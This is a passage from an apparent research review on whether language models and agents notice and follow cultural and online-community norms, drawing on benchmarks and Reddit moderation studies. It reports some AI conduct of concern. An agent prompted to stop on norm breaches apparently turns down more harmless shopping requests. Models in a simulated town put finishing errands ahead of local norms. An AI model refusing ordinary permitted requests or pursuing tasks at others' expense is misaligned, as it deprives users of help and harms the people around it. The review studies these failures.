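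Some newer tests drop the yes-or-no format. *CRISP* (2026) uses 222 situations drawn from questions about 19 cultures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger relative of Luna, reads the relevant norm and rates each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), the model writes out the norm itself, and a judge model deducts points if it leaves out conditions and exceptions or generalises too far. This task is closer to what an agent needs to do in a code repository, where applying a rule without its exceptions can do damage. Both methods avoid an ambiguous "Neither" but depend on the judge. In *CRISP*, people agreed with the GPT judge about as well as they agreed with each other.

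### Acting instead of answering

A model that can judge someone else's manners may still overlook manners when carrying out a task. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* with CASA, a benchmark that covers 17 countries. They gave models the same requests in an ordinary chat and as agents operating a simulated shopping site or Reddit-like forum.

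In one request, a user wants to give a loudly ticking clock to a friend in China who has just had a baby. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock evokes sending someone off to their end, so the gift suggests bad luck. In another, a user in Thailand asks whether it is fine to take a selfie with a monk. Each prompt names the country but gives no hint that anything is wrong. The researchers counted how often the model's reply acknowledged the problem.

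| Model | Shopping, chat | Shopping, agent | Forum, chat | Forum, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 7.9% | 57.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 5.4% | 46.9% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 12.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.2% | 2.5% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 9.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |

The abstract gives the agents' rate as under 10%, which is correct for every untuned model except GPT-3.5 in the shopping tasks. The drop from chat to agent is large in the forum tasks and smaller in the shopping tasks, where models detected little even in chat.

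The two settings differed in more than the need to act. The agent's prompt also told it to complete tasks, displayed the structure of a web page and included two worked examples in which no cultural problem arose. To test how much these details mattered, the researchers swapped in examples with cultural problems and told the agent to stop and explain why if a request broke a norm. GPT-4 then detected 32% of the problems when shopping and 53% in the forum, both higher than in plain chat. Evidently it could already detect many of these problems but did not do so under the original prompt. The new prompt also made the agent more hesitant, and the share of problem-free shopping requests that GPT-4 handled helpfully fell from 91% to 72%.

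A second set of tasks gave the agent misleading material, either a shop that sold only clocks or forum comments claiming that people could treat monks casually. GPT-4o went along with this material in 46% of shopping tasks and 57% of forum tasks, while GPT-4o mini did so in 36% and 15%. The abstract's rate of over 40% holds for GPT-4o in both settings, but for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 only in the forum.

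Although CASA includes a forum, the norms it tests are national. The agent passes by recognising what people in Thailand expect, and CASA doesn't score whether it behaves as the forum's regulars would like. An agent does well by disregarding comments that contradict a country's norms. This may reward the opposite of what a newcomer to a subreddit has to do, which is treat comments as evidence of the group's norms. A capable agent could tell these situations apart, but CASA doesn't test whether it can.

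Qiu and colleagues also tested whether training transfers, using GPT-3.5 trained on 10,000 questions and answers derived from CultureBank, a collection of cultural norms gathered from online communities. In chat, the share of shopping problems it noticed rose from 20% to 38%. When it worked as an agent, the share fell from 12% to 10% in shopping and rose from 9% to 15% in the forum. Its success on general web tasks stayed below 4%. Practice at answering questions about national norms thus carried over only weakly to acting on norms of the same kind. GPT-3.5 is an old and weak agent, and a stronger one might make better use of such training. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that etiquette data alone would improve an agent's conduct in a code repository.

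Models show a similar gap between knowing and noticing in conversation. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,060 human-written scenarios covering 60 countries. In one, Jim and Sasha are planning work with their Dutch colleague Mary. One model plays Jim, and the model under test plays Sasha. Jim suggests 27 April, King's Day, a Dutch public holiday, and the tested model gets credit for awareness if it recognises the problem unprompted. Jim then hints that the date may not suit everyone, and the model gets credit for knowledge if it can say why. Finally, Jim proposes something that conflicts with a value widely held in the Netherlands, such as the importance of leisure, and Sasha has to agree on a schedule without offending anyone.

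GPT-4o had the highest score for everyday cultural knowledge, at 61%, but detected the problem unprompted in only 45% of scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on knowledge, at 58%, but detected the problem in 69%. Knowledge also predicted behaviour poorly. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had more than twice Mistral-7B's knowledge score (46% against 20%), but both reached their goal without causing a conflict about 43% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so most often, in 58% of scenarios, and in nearly all the others it violated someone else's norms in pursuing its goal.

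One weakness of the comparison is that the behaviour score depends on the clash of values at the end as well as on facts like the date of King's Day. A model could know every holiday and still fail because it misjudged how much the Dutch value their free time. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, was also the judge, and it agreed with human annotators in over 88% of a sample of 450 conversations.

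Some models in *SocialCC* avoided mistakes without knowing the local norm. For example, chrysanthemums signify mourning in the Netherlands. Models that showed no knowledge of this still advised against giving them to a Dutch patient, because they associated the flower with death in China. They used a Chinese norm as a default assumption about another country. The guess was right in this case, but the same reasoning would rule out a suitable gift in a country where chrysanthemums have no such meaning.

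Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found the same gap in a simpler task. Their dataset, CAPRI, consists of conversations with more or fewer clues to the user's background, and a good reply uses the measurement units of the user's country. Models could infer the user's background and recall the matching units, but often failed to use them unless the prompt told them to work through these steps in order. This is an easy fix when the developer knows which convention matters. A developer could likewise tell a coding agent to look up a project's changelog format before editing, but would first have to know that the project keeps a changelog.

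The researchers also examined how models interpret expressions of time and quantity, whose meaning varies between cultures. Models adapted more as they received more clues, but their initial interpretations were not neutral and sometimes matched usage in the country where the model's developer was based.

A model that acts over a whole day also has to keep to norms when they are inconvenient. *LiveCultureBench* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has a model play one of 1,000 residents of a simulated town, with profiles drawn from Melbourne census data. The model has errands to finish between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Each place in the town has its own norms, taken from CultureBank and filtered by the resident's nationality. The other residents have instructions to tempt the model into breaking these norms, for example by being loud somewhere quiet. At every step, Gemini 3 Pro judges which norms the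 model has violated, and the researchers average the share violated over the day.

As residents from more cultures joined the interactions, models followed the norms less but completed almost the same share of errands. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, also declined. Models did better in apartments and parks than in offices, restaurants and shopping malls. Pham and colleagues conclude that models often put the task before the norm. This is plausible, but residents from more cultures may also have brought more varied temptations, so some of the decline may reflect social pressure. In either case, measuring only completed errands would not have revealed the problem, just as functional tests did not reveal the norms that the Jinja agent broke.

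### Groups smaller than a country

The simplest way to test the effect of group size would be to ask similar questions about smaller groups. IndoCulture (Koto, Mahendra, Aisyah and Baldwin, 2024), which Rao and colleagues cite, takes a step in this direction by testing cultural commonsense across eleven Indonesian provinces. But if scores were lower for provinces than for Indonesia as a whole, group size might not be the reason, because people also write less about a province than about a country. Isolating size would require comparing provinces and countries that appear about equally often in the training data. Even then, a province is much larger than a software project, and it has local media and long-standing customs for outsiders to describe.

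National benchmarks also leave out many norms that vary within a country. Qiu and colleagues removed norms on which people in the same country significantly disagreed. Wu and colleagues chose 24 questions from the World Values Survey and paired each with countries where more than 80% of respondents gave the same answer. The survey's statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay, for instance, can be used only for countries with a clear majority view. NormAd draws on the Cultural Atlas, which records the dominant account of each country's customs.

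These choices are reasonable, because a test with one correct answer is unfair if half the population would give another. But they mean that a high score shows command of the norms a country most agrees on. An agent in a forum or a code repository can't skip disputed norms. If two maintainers disagree about how much documentation a change needs, an agent submitting that change still has to decide how much to include.

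In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), participants from five countries agreed least when they judged scenes set in their own culture. The scenes, adapted from NormAd and another source, presented conflicts between a norm and a personal preference, and participants said what the person should do. At a family dinner in Ukraine, for example, the norm is to finish the meal and compliment the host, but the guest would rather leave some food to show satisfaction. Perhaps outsiders have learned a simple rule, while insiders also know when people ignore it.

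If so, an answer key with one correct label may be closer to the outsider's rule. Models in the same study could match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how far people would disagree. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and the human responses was 0.24. For an agent in a small forum, knowing that regulars are divided can be as useful as knowing the majority view, because disagreement is a reason to ask before acting.

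### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Critics object that tests like these reduce culture to nationality. In the simulated Melbourne, for example, the model playing a Greek resident must follow norms for Greeks, even in an office full of people from elsewhere. The test doesn't cover the office's own customs, such as whether people knock before entering, although a colleague would probably notice a breach of those first.

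Pham and colleagues concede that filtering norms by nationality is a "simplifying proxy". They warn against reading the scores as facts about real people and encourage anyone who extends the benchmark to represent disagreement about norms. They argue that a controlled setting can still reveal how models fail. This seems right for findings that compare a model with itself, such as the drop in adherence in mixed company. The argument is less convincing as a reason to rank models by how well they understand Greek or Vietnamese people.

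Theories of national culture can also predict online behaviour poorly. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) studied questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, a former question-and-answer site. They compared the wording with seven expectations from research on cultural differences, such as that people in Western societies are more individualistic. The questions clearly fitted two expectations, showed a mixed pattern on four, and did not match the one about how directly people communicate.

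The researchers suggest that an anonymous site may weaken the pressure to conform, and that cultures have changed since scholars formed these expectations. The measurements may also have been too crude, since they counted types of words in questions that were often machine-translated. But if the site itself changed how people wrote, a model given only each user's country would have misjudged some of them, because it lacked information about how people behave on Yahoo! Answers.

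Country labels still have some use. In the five-country study of conflicts between norms and preferences, the country where a scene took place was the main influence on whether people chose the norm. It also shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. A stranger guessing how to behave at a dinner does better if they know the country. The objection is stronger when someone uses a country score to predict conduct in groups that aren't organised by country, such as most subreddits and software projects.

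Rao and colleagues acknowledge that NormAd treats culture as static and that this can reinforce stereotypes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in *SocialCC* and suggest adding sources that keep up with changing norms. A fixed answer key cannot show whether a model would notice that a norm has changed. Noticing matters more in a group whose moderators can rewrite a rule overnight.

Rao and colleagues respond to these criticisms mainly by letting users supply their own norms. This takes little work in the rule-given condition. A tester could replace "avoid eating with your left hand" with a subreddit's rule against jokes, write matching scenes, and keep the rest of the procedure. The resulting test of local norms would have the same format as the national one, so running the same models on both would come close to directly measuring predictive transfer for stated rules. The comparison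 would not cover a group's unwritten norms.

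## Records of how local norms vary and change

An agent that joins a forum knowing only general manners will do well if forums are similar, write down what they expect, and don't change those expectations. Reddit has unusually good records for checking these conditions, because researchers can collect what moderators removed, what users voted for, and what the posted rules said at different times.

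### Norms that most, some or few subreddits enforce

When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces its text with a marker. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, therefore saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they collected 2.8 million removed comments from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

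These data show what the moderators of r/science removed from their own forum, but not what they would have done with a comment from r/nba. To estimate that, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. All 100 classifiers then judged every removed comment. The researchers grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, and read samples of the comments to work out which norm each had broken. They sorted the norms into three scales:

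- Macro norms hold almost everywhere. The researchers found eight by looking at comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. They include norms against racist or homophobic slurs, personal attacks and abuse of moderators.
- Meso norms hold in some groups of subreddits. There were 21, such as the norm against jokes in a group of 22 subreddits that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians.
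- Micro norms belong to single subreddits that fitted no group. There were 15, spread over four subreddits. In r/askscience, for example, moderators removed half-remembered science from high school.

Some of the narrower norms contradict ordinary manners. Comments that only said thank you were liable to be removed in r/AskReddit, r/askscience and two of the groups, perhaps because they add nothing for other readers. A model that had learned from national etiquette to thank people would make a mistake there. A forum's subject doesn't reliably predict its norms either, since r/science and r/askscience were in different groups, while r/nba, r/depression and r/funny were in the same one.

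The counts of 8, 21 and 15 are not shares of all norms, because the researchers looked for ten topics in each group of comments and so could not have found more than ten macro norms. Another approach is to count violations instead of norms. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that 70% of violations are widely recognised problems such as incivility, hate speech and spam. If so, general manners would prevent most of the violations that people commit. But an agent that is already polite rarely commits those, so most of its remaining risk would come from local norms.

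Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much local knowledge adds. They used the same removals, from the 97 subreddits that still existed. A classifier trained on comments from many subreddits, without being told which subreddit each came from, had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it ranked a random removed comment above a random surviving one 80% of the time. Classifiers trained on each subreddit separately reached 0.90, halving the ranking errors. Local differences may account for slightly less than the whole gap, because the general classifier was trained on only 60 of the subreddits.

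Researchers who want to apply one measure to all of Reddit have to leave out the norms specific to each subreddit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) counted only violations of the eight macro norms, and acknowledged that it missed comments that broke only a subreddit's own rules. A benchmark of online norms built the same way could give a high score to an agent whose comments moderators keep removing for breaking local rules.

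### What broad values capture

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used votes to study what users like, rather than removals, which show what moderators forbid. They studied 16,000 highly upvoted comments, half from 2016 and half from 2022, from 80 of the same subreddits. They gave GPT-4o each comment with the one it replied to, and asked for up to three traits that might explain the reply's popularity. After merging similar answers, they called a trait macro if it appeared in at least 75% of the subreddits, meso if in 25–75%, and micro if in fewer.

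| Scale | Norms behind removals, 2016–17 | Valued traits, 2016 | Valued traits, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Meso | 21 | 13 | 20 |
| Micro | 15 | 47 | 49 |

Humor and being relatable were the only macro values in both years, and being concise was also one in 2016. The micro figures in the two studies are not comparable because a micro value could appear in as many as 20 subreddits. GPT-4o also made mistakes. Two people checked 160 comments and found that, on average, 77% of the traits it named were present.

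In 2016, humor was a valued trait in all 80 subreddits that Goyal and colleagues studied, including r/science, where moderators were removing jokes. Moderators and voters may want different things. Another possible explanation is that the study excluded removed comments, so its data may include only the better jokes.

Goyal and colleagues combined measures of supportiveness, agreement and politeness into one score for prosocial behaviour and compared it with the votes comments received. In 2022, the link was negative in 82% of the subreddits where it was statistically significant. In r/photoshopbattles, by contrast, prosocial comments were much more likely to do well in votes.

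The researchers also checked how many of the valued traits this score could detect. In 2022, only 10 of the 72 traits had at least a quarter of their comments rated highly prosocial, and in 2016 only 14 of 64 did. The test was fairly strict, because a comment had to score at least one standard deviation above the average to count, and only about 16% of comments would do so in a bell-shaped distribution. The result shows that prosocial behaviour is a poor substitute for a list of what a forum values, but not that it is irrelevant.

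*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured such dimensions more finely by estimating how approval changes when only a comment's style does. A language model rewrote comments from 13 subreddits at five levels of a dimension such as formality, while keeping the content the same. Another model, trained on one subreddit's past votes, then predicted how its users would receive each version. If "thank you" gets a higher predicted score than "ty!", the difference suggests how much those users like formality.

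In political subreddits, predicted approval hardly changed between formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became casual. In science subreddits, it rose with supportiveness, more strongly in r/askscience than in its parody, r/shittyaskscience. All the forums preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, so a general assumption about forums would have got the direction of this preference right but misjudged its strength. These results rest on predictions for comments that nobody posted. On pairs of real comments, the vote predictor picked the more popular one 73.9% of the time.

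People adjust their style to the forum. Park and colleagues compared comments by the same users in r/wallstreetbets, known for profane jargon and risky trades, and in r/stocks. In r/stocks these users were more formal, polite and supportive and made fewer jokes. Their style changed much less between r/wallstreetbets and r/wallstreetbetsnew, a forum founded by some dissatisfied r/wallstreetbets members. All three forums were about investing, so a newcomer could not have told from the subject which style to use.

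Values designed for comparing countries can also distinguish forums to some extent. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, including tradition, benevolence and self-direction, which researchers use to compare what people in different cultures care about. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) applied them to about 12,000 subreddits. Some results were predictable, with r/Bible and r/Quakers among the forums most favourable to tradition and r/exmuslim and r/Satan among the least.

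The list for benevolence is more surprising because it includes not only r/RandomKindness and r/Petloss, a forum for grieving pet owners, but also r/freebsd and r/NixOS, which are about operating systems, and r/ansible, which is about a tool for configuring computers. This is probably because people in all of them spend much of their time helping strangers. But a newcomer who knows only that a forum values benevolence knows almost nothing about how to help there. A grieving owner should get sympathy, while someone whose server won't start may need to be asked for the error log.

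### How much of a forum's norms its rules contain

Posted rules could supply some of the missing detail. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, examined 100,000 subreddits and found that rules depended on each subreddit's context but had common features across the site. However, Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported that about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules at the time, and that most of the norms they inferred from removals did not appear in written rules. For example, r/AskReddit moderators removed comments that used Wikipedia links to support an argument, although no rule forbade this.

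Kim and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate how much a subreddit's written rules convey about what its moderators remove. They asked ChatGPT whether moderators would remove a comment, first giving it only the subreddit's name and then adding the written rules. They compared its answers with those of a classifier trained on that subreddit's past removals. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most of the removed comments without flagging many others.

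| Subreddit | ChatGPT, name only | ChatGPT, written rules | Trained on past removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| r/Games | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| r/churning | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| r/DIY | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

In these five subreddits, the rules closed between a seventh and just under half of the gap between predictions made from the subreddit's name alone and predictions based on thousands of removals. The researchers chose the five because the gap was large. Across all 97 subreddits, the rules didn't help, and the average score fell from 0.70 to 0.68. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. When ChatGPT had only the name, it was asked to predict what moderators would do, but when it had the rules, it was asked what the rules prohibited. Moderators don't remove everything their rules prohibit, and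 they remove some things the rules don't mention.

Kim and colleagues had the trained classifiers score individual words and phrases to see what they had learned. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal. This fits a written rule against threads about one's own team, though the data don't show whether the removed comments appeared in such threads. In r/Games, the names of games and companies predicted removal. The researchers read the comments and found that many were complaints about game companies. A newcomer could hardly have inferred this pattern from a general norm against low-quality comments. Place names such as "Utah" also scored unusually high in r/Games, which suggests that it enforces the common rule against off-topic comments more strictly than other forums do.

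Even a macro norm can be stricter in one forum than in another. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word "mod", short for moderator. That overstates how risky the word is. Half the comments in the data were removed ones, compared with about 5% on Reddit as a whole. If the count comes from this balanced sample, as it appears to, a removal rate of 90% corresponds to about 32% in ordinary use:

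```
odds in the sample:  0.90 / 0.10 = 9
odds on Reddit:      9 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.47
removal rate:        0.47 / 1.47 = 0.32
```

This is still more than six times the usual rate. Some moderators evidently tolerate little discussion of moderation, but most comments that mention moderators would not be removed. The researchers warn that the classifiers may have learned accidental patterns instead of what moderators intended. An agent that inferred norms from the same removals could make the same mistake.

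### How evidence thins in small communities

All these findings come from large forums. The subreddits in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' study had an average of 5.8 million subscribers, and the researchers chose them because training a classifier takes thousands of examples. They collected removed comments from 41,097 subreddits over ten months but found fewer than 10 in most of them. The 100 subreddits they kept accounted for roughly four-fifths of all the removals.

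An agent can learn little from ten removals. The generic prior in the earlier example of blunt jokes had the weight of 20 observations, and ten months of observations in a typical subreddit would not have outweighed it. Most of those removals would also be for slurs and spam, so an agent would learn nothing new from them.

A newcomer sees even less than the researchers, who saved each comment before a moderator could remove it. The newcomer finds only the markers that replaced removed comments. A norm that nobody has yet broken leaves no markers, because moderators have never had to enforce it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call such a norm "passive". Members of a small forum about a television series, for example, may strongly disapprove of spoilers even though moderators have never removed one.

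Reading removed comments may not be enough either. Three of Chandrasekharan's colleagues read ten example comments for each of 100 topics and tried to name the norm behind each topic, but they failed for 32. The classifiers' errors may explain some of these failures, but the researchers also blamed their lack of background knowledge and not seeing the conversations around the comments.

Small forums also tend to have fewer written rules. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) traced the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023. Larger communities were more likely to adopt each of the 12 types of rule they studied, even after the researchers allowed for the influence of similar communities and shared moderators. So the forums with the fewest removals to learn from often also have the fewest written rules.

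Other forums can fill part of the gap. Van Koevering and colleagues found that subreddits on similar topics tended to adopt the same rules, especially about what is off-topic, and that moderators who ran several forums seemed to carry rules between them. Having many users in common was associated with significantly less copying for seven of the 19 outcomes they examined, and with significantly more for none. An agent in a small astronomy forum could therefore reasonably start from the rules of other science forums. The overhypothesis that similar forums have similar rules helps a learner with little evidence, but it comes from knowing forums, and an agent would not learn it from the etiquette of 75 countries.

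### How often subreddits change their rules

Van Koevering and colleagues took their rules from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. They sorted each rule into one of 12 categories and measured how much each category changed:

```
V = total change in the number of rules / total number of rules seen
```

Both totals cover every subreddit and every monthly copy. If a subreddit has three rules about off-topic posts in each of ten copies, it adds 30 to the denominator. If it gains a fourth rule between copies, it adds one to the numerator.

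Rules about enforcement, such as when moderators may ban someone, changed most, with V at 1.08. Rules about off-topic posts and about harassment changed least, at 0.70. So the norms a newcomer is most likely to know already are among the more stable. The ranking is more informative than the values, which are too high to be monthly rates of change. The archive held on average fewer than five copies per subreddit, at uneven intervals, so one recorded change may cover years. The researchers used a language model to categorise the rules, and it agreed with the majority of human coders only 67% of the time. A small change of wording could therefore look like one rule being removed and another added.

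They also found 2,691 "replacements", in which the mix of rule categories changed by at least half between one copy and the next. This happened in about a third of the archive's roughly 7,900 pairs of consecutive copies. Averaged over all the subreddits and the full twelve and a half years, that is 0.09 replacements per subreddit per year. The true rate could be higher, because many subreddits did not exist for the whole period and the archive missed some changes. A replacement can be a smaller change than the word suggests. For example, a subreddit with one rule qualifies if it adds a second of another type, and the most common result of a replacement was one extra rule.

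The earlier calculation about outdated norms used an invented 10% yearly chance of change for each norm. The figure of 0.09 is for whole sets of rules, so it neither confirms nor refutes that assumption. The calculation also assumed that norms change independently, which is doubtful because many subreddits changed several rules together, sometimes in response to Reddit itself. After the site's redesign in May 2018, for example, subreddits became much more likely to adopt rules about politics and voting. If an agent finds one outdated rule in an old copy of a forum's rules, that is a sign that others may be outdated too.

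Members seem to notice new rules. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which followed 5,225 communities for more than five years, found that opinions of how a community was run improved immediately after it added a rule. The effect wore off after about six months.

### Changes that no rule records

What users approve of can shift while the rules stay the same. Goyal and colleagues compared 2016 with 2022 in two subreddits. In r/2007scape, a forum about an old online game, they found 13 traits across the two years, 7 of which appeared in both. "Agreement" appeared only in 2016 and "critical perspective" only in 2022. In r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum about women's perspectives, 12 of 13 traits appeared in both years.

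The contrast suggests that some forums change faster than others, but it is weak evidence of how fast. Each list comes from only 100 comments, and the researchers say their sample can't measure how the frequency of a trait changed. They also grouped the traits separately for each year, so some differences between years may come from the labels.

Park and colleagues tracked predicted approval in half-year steps from 2019 to 2023. In r/republican and r/democrats, the preference for humor and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. Investors' forums changed after r/wallstreetbetsnew split off from r/wallstreetbets in 2021. The new forum became more supportive and less humorous, like r/stocks, while r/wallstreetbets moved in the opposite direction. An agent that had learned the norms of r/wallstreetbets before the split would have misjudged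 both forums afterwards, and it could not have detected the change from either forum's name.

Such shifts are hard to predict. Park and colleagues tried to predict changes after 2021 from how strongly a community felt about a behaviour and how much its members agreed. Changes tended to be larger where feelings were strong and members disagreed, but the two measures together explained only 9% to 28% of the variation, depending on the dimension.

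### A new norm about AI

Older models could not have learned some norms in training, such as rules about AI-generated content, which few communities had reason to write before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI Rules?* (2024) compared the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and in 2024 to see how common rules about AI had become. Van Koevering and colleagues cite this work as evidence that these rules spread rapidly.

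Software projects began writing their own policies in the same period, and their policies differed. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, told its developers to presume that code from a language model was tainted and not to commit it without written approval from the core team. In October 2025 Fedora, also a version of Linux, decided to accept AI-assisted contributions as long as the contributor takes responsibility for them.

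Training data that ended in 2023 would include none of these decisions, and a generic prior would be of little use because Gentoo forbids what Fedora accepts. An agent can learn each project's rules by reading its pages before starting work. Projects usually keep these pages under version control, along with their contribution guides and context files, so an agent can often also see when the maintainers last changed a rule and how it was worded before. Few subreddits have a similarly convenient record for newcomers.

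## Controlled tests on subreddits

Researchers can test a model's answers against a subreddit's votes and moderators' decisions. They show the model a real comment, either alone or with the subreddit's rules and some of its moderators' earlier rulings, and compare its answer with how people there reacted. Most of these tests ask the model to judge someone else's conduct, as the question about Sarah does, but by the standards of one forum instead of one country.

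### Predicting which comments a subreddit will like

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise the comments a community values. It uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/science, r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/2007scape. Half the comments had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the other half came from below the 70th percentile. The researchers excluded comments that users had deleted or moderators had removed, so the task is to tell a subreddit's highest-scoring comments from its ordinary ones, not to spot violations.

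The researchers gave some models only a prompt. They trained others on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The main measure was AUROC, which here shows how well a model ranks valued comments above ordinary ones. They also reported F1 scores.

| Model | Information given with each comment | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | None | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | None | 0.58 | 0.41 |
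| GPT-4o, prompted | Subreddit's name and description | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Name, description and the comment it replied to | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained | None | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained | Name, description and the comment it replied to | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits | None | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ModernBERT, trained on each subreddit separately | None | 0.74 | 0.72 |

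The subreddit's name and description helped little, raising AUROC by 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for the other two prompted models. No prompted model scored above 0.62. ModernBERT, a text classifier that the researchers trained on each subreddit's own votes, reached 0.74 without seeing the conversation.

Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The prompted models could answer only HIGH or LOW, so their answers could not rank one HIGH comment above another, while ModernBERT gave each comment a graded score. The prompt also asked whether a comment would be in the top 5% of upvotes, although half the test comments were in that group. If a model used 5% as the base rate, HIGH would be the better guess only when the evidence was more than 19 times as likely for a valued comment as for an ordinary one.

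This wording may partly explain why models with a plain prompt missed over 80% of valued comments. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught models to confuse desirable comments with sanitised ones. That may also be true, but a model would miss valued comments too if the wording led it to treat only one comment in twenty as valued. The 80% figure also doesn't seem to apply to every prompted model. On a balanced set, a model that finds fewer than 20% of valued comments can't have an F1 above 0.33, even with no false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.41, so the 80% figure fits GPT-5-mini better.

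The results are also dated. The comments come from May 2016 to February 2017, and there are now newer models than GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. A newer model might identify more of what these forums liked, or it might reflect the tastes of later years and misjudge these older comments.

Separate training for each subreddit improved ModernBERT by only 0.01, far less than the gain from 0.80 to 0.90 that Kim and colleagues found for removals. A pooled classifier can often infer a comment's subreddit from its topic, and it also learns from far more comments, so the small gain does not establish that forums like the same things even though they forbid different ones. For logistic regression, a much simpler method, separate training raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69.

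The researchers also examined which features of a comment made a classifier predict approval. In the advice forums, prosocial language (agreement, politeness and support) was the strongest predictor of approval. In the gaming, science and politics forums, it counted slightly against a comment. Writing in the first person raised predicted approval in advice forums, where people want to hear about personal experience, and lowered it in science forums.

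### Giving models a list of human values

One prompt in this study is directly relevant to whether broad cultural knowledge helps with a forum. It listed Schwartz's ten cross-cultural values, and the model had to identify which of them the comment expressed, which the community was likely to care about, and whether the two sets matched.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, with values | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, with values |
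|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

F1 rose for all three models, but their ability to rank comments hardly changed, except for a modest gain by GPT-5-mini, which had started close to chance. F1 can rise simply because a model says HIGH more often. With "hits" for valued comments that the model labels HIGH,

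```
F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)
```

Suppose a test has 100 valued and 100 ordinary comments. With a plain prompt, a model labels 30 of the valued and 14 of the ordinary comments HIGH. With the list of values, it labels more of both kinds HIGH, 39 of the valued and 23 of the ordinary.

```
plain prompt:  60 / (60 + 14 + 70) = 0.42
with values:   78 / (78 + 23 + 61) = 0.48
```

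These invented counts give almost the same F1 scores as GPT-4o's, but the model gets no better at telling the two kinds of comment apart. Both times, it labels 16 more valued comments than ordinary ones HIGH. A model with no understanding could get an F1 of 0.67, higher than any prompted model in the study, by labelling everything HIGH.

So the list of values mostly made the models less strict. GPT-4o reached the same AUROC of 0.60 when given three example comments from the same subreddit, each labelled HIGH or LOW. Schwartz's values may be too coarse for this task, since forums as different as r/Petloss and r/NixOS both rank high on benevolence.

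But this test of broad value knowledge is inconclusive. The plain-prompt scores in this comparison are identical to those from the runs without the subreddit's name, so the models may not have been told which community they were judging. If they weren't, they could only guess which values it cared about. Schwartz's values were presumably also in all three models' training data, so the prompt repeated a familiar framework rather than introducing a new one.

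### Where GPT-4o's judgement went wrong

To see what lay behind the errors, Goyal and colleagues read 150 comments that GPT-4o had misjudged after reasoning step by step, ten from each subreddit. They found six types of error:

- It misunderstood what the subreddit rewards. In gaming forums, for example, it dismissed inside jokes and memes as irrelevant.
- It treated short or punchy comments as low effort, even where people often upvote them.
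- It found a reply unclear because it could not see the thread.
- It applied the wrong standard of evidence. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or lacked nuance.
- It took jokes or sarcasm literally, or dismissed them.
- It marked comments down for profanity that was common in the forum and aimed at nobody.

The errors caused by missing threads are a fault of the test, which showed GPT-4o each comment alone in these runs. Several of the other errors resemble those of the agent that joined the rude forum with a strong generic prior. GPT-4o seems to treat long, clean and serious comments as good ones. That is a reasonable default for an unfamiliar forum, but it is wrong for many of the comments that r/2007scape users like. A model that answers etiquette questions about 75 countries very well could have the same default,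 and those questions would not reveal it.

### Choosing the reply a community prefers

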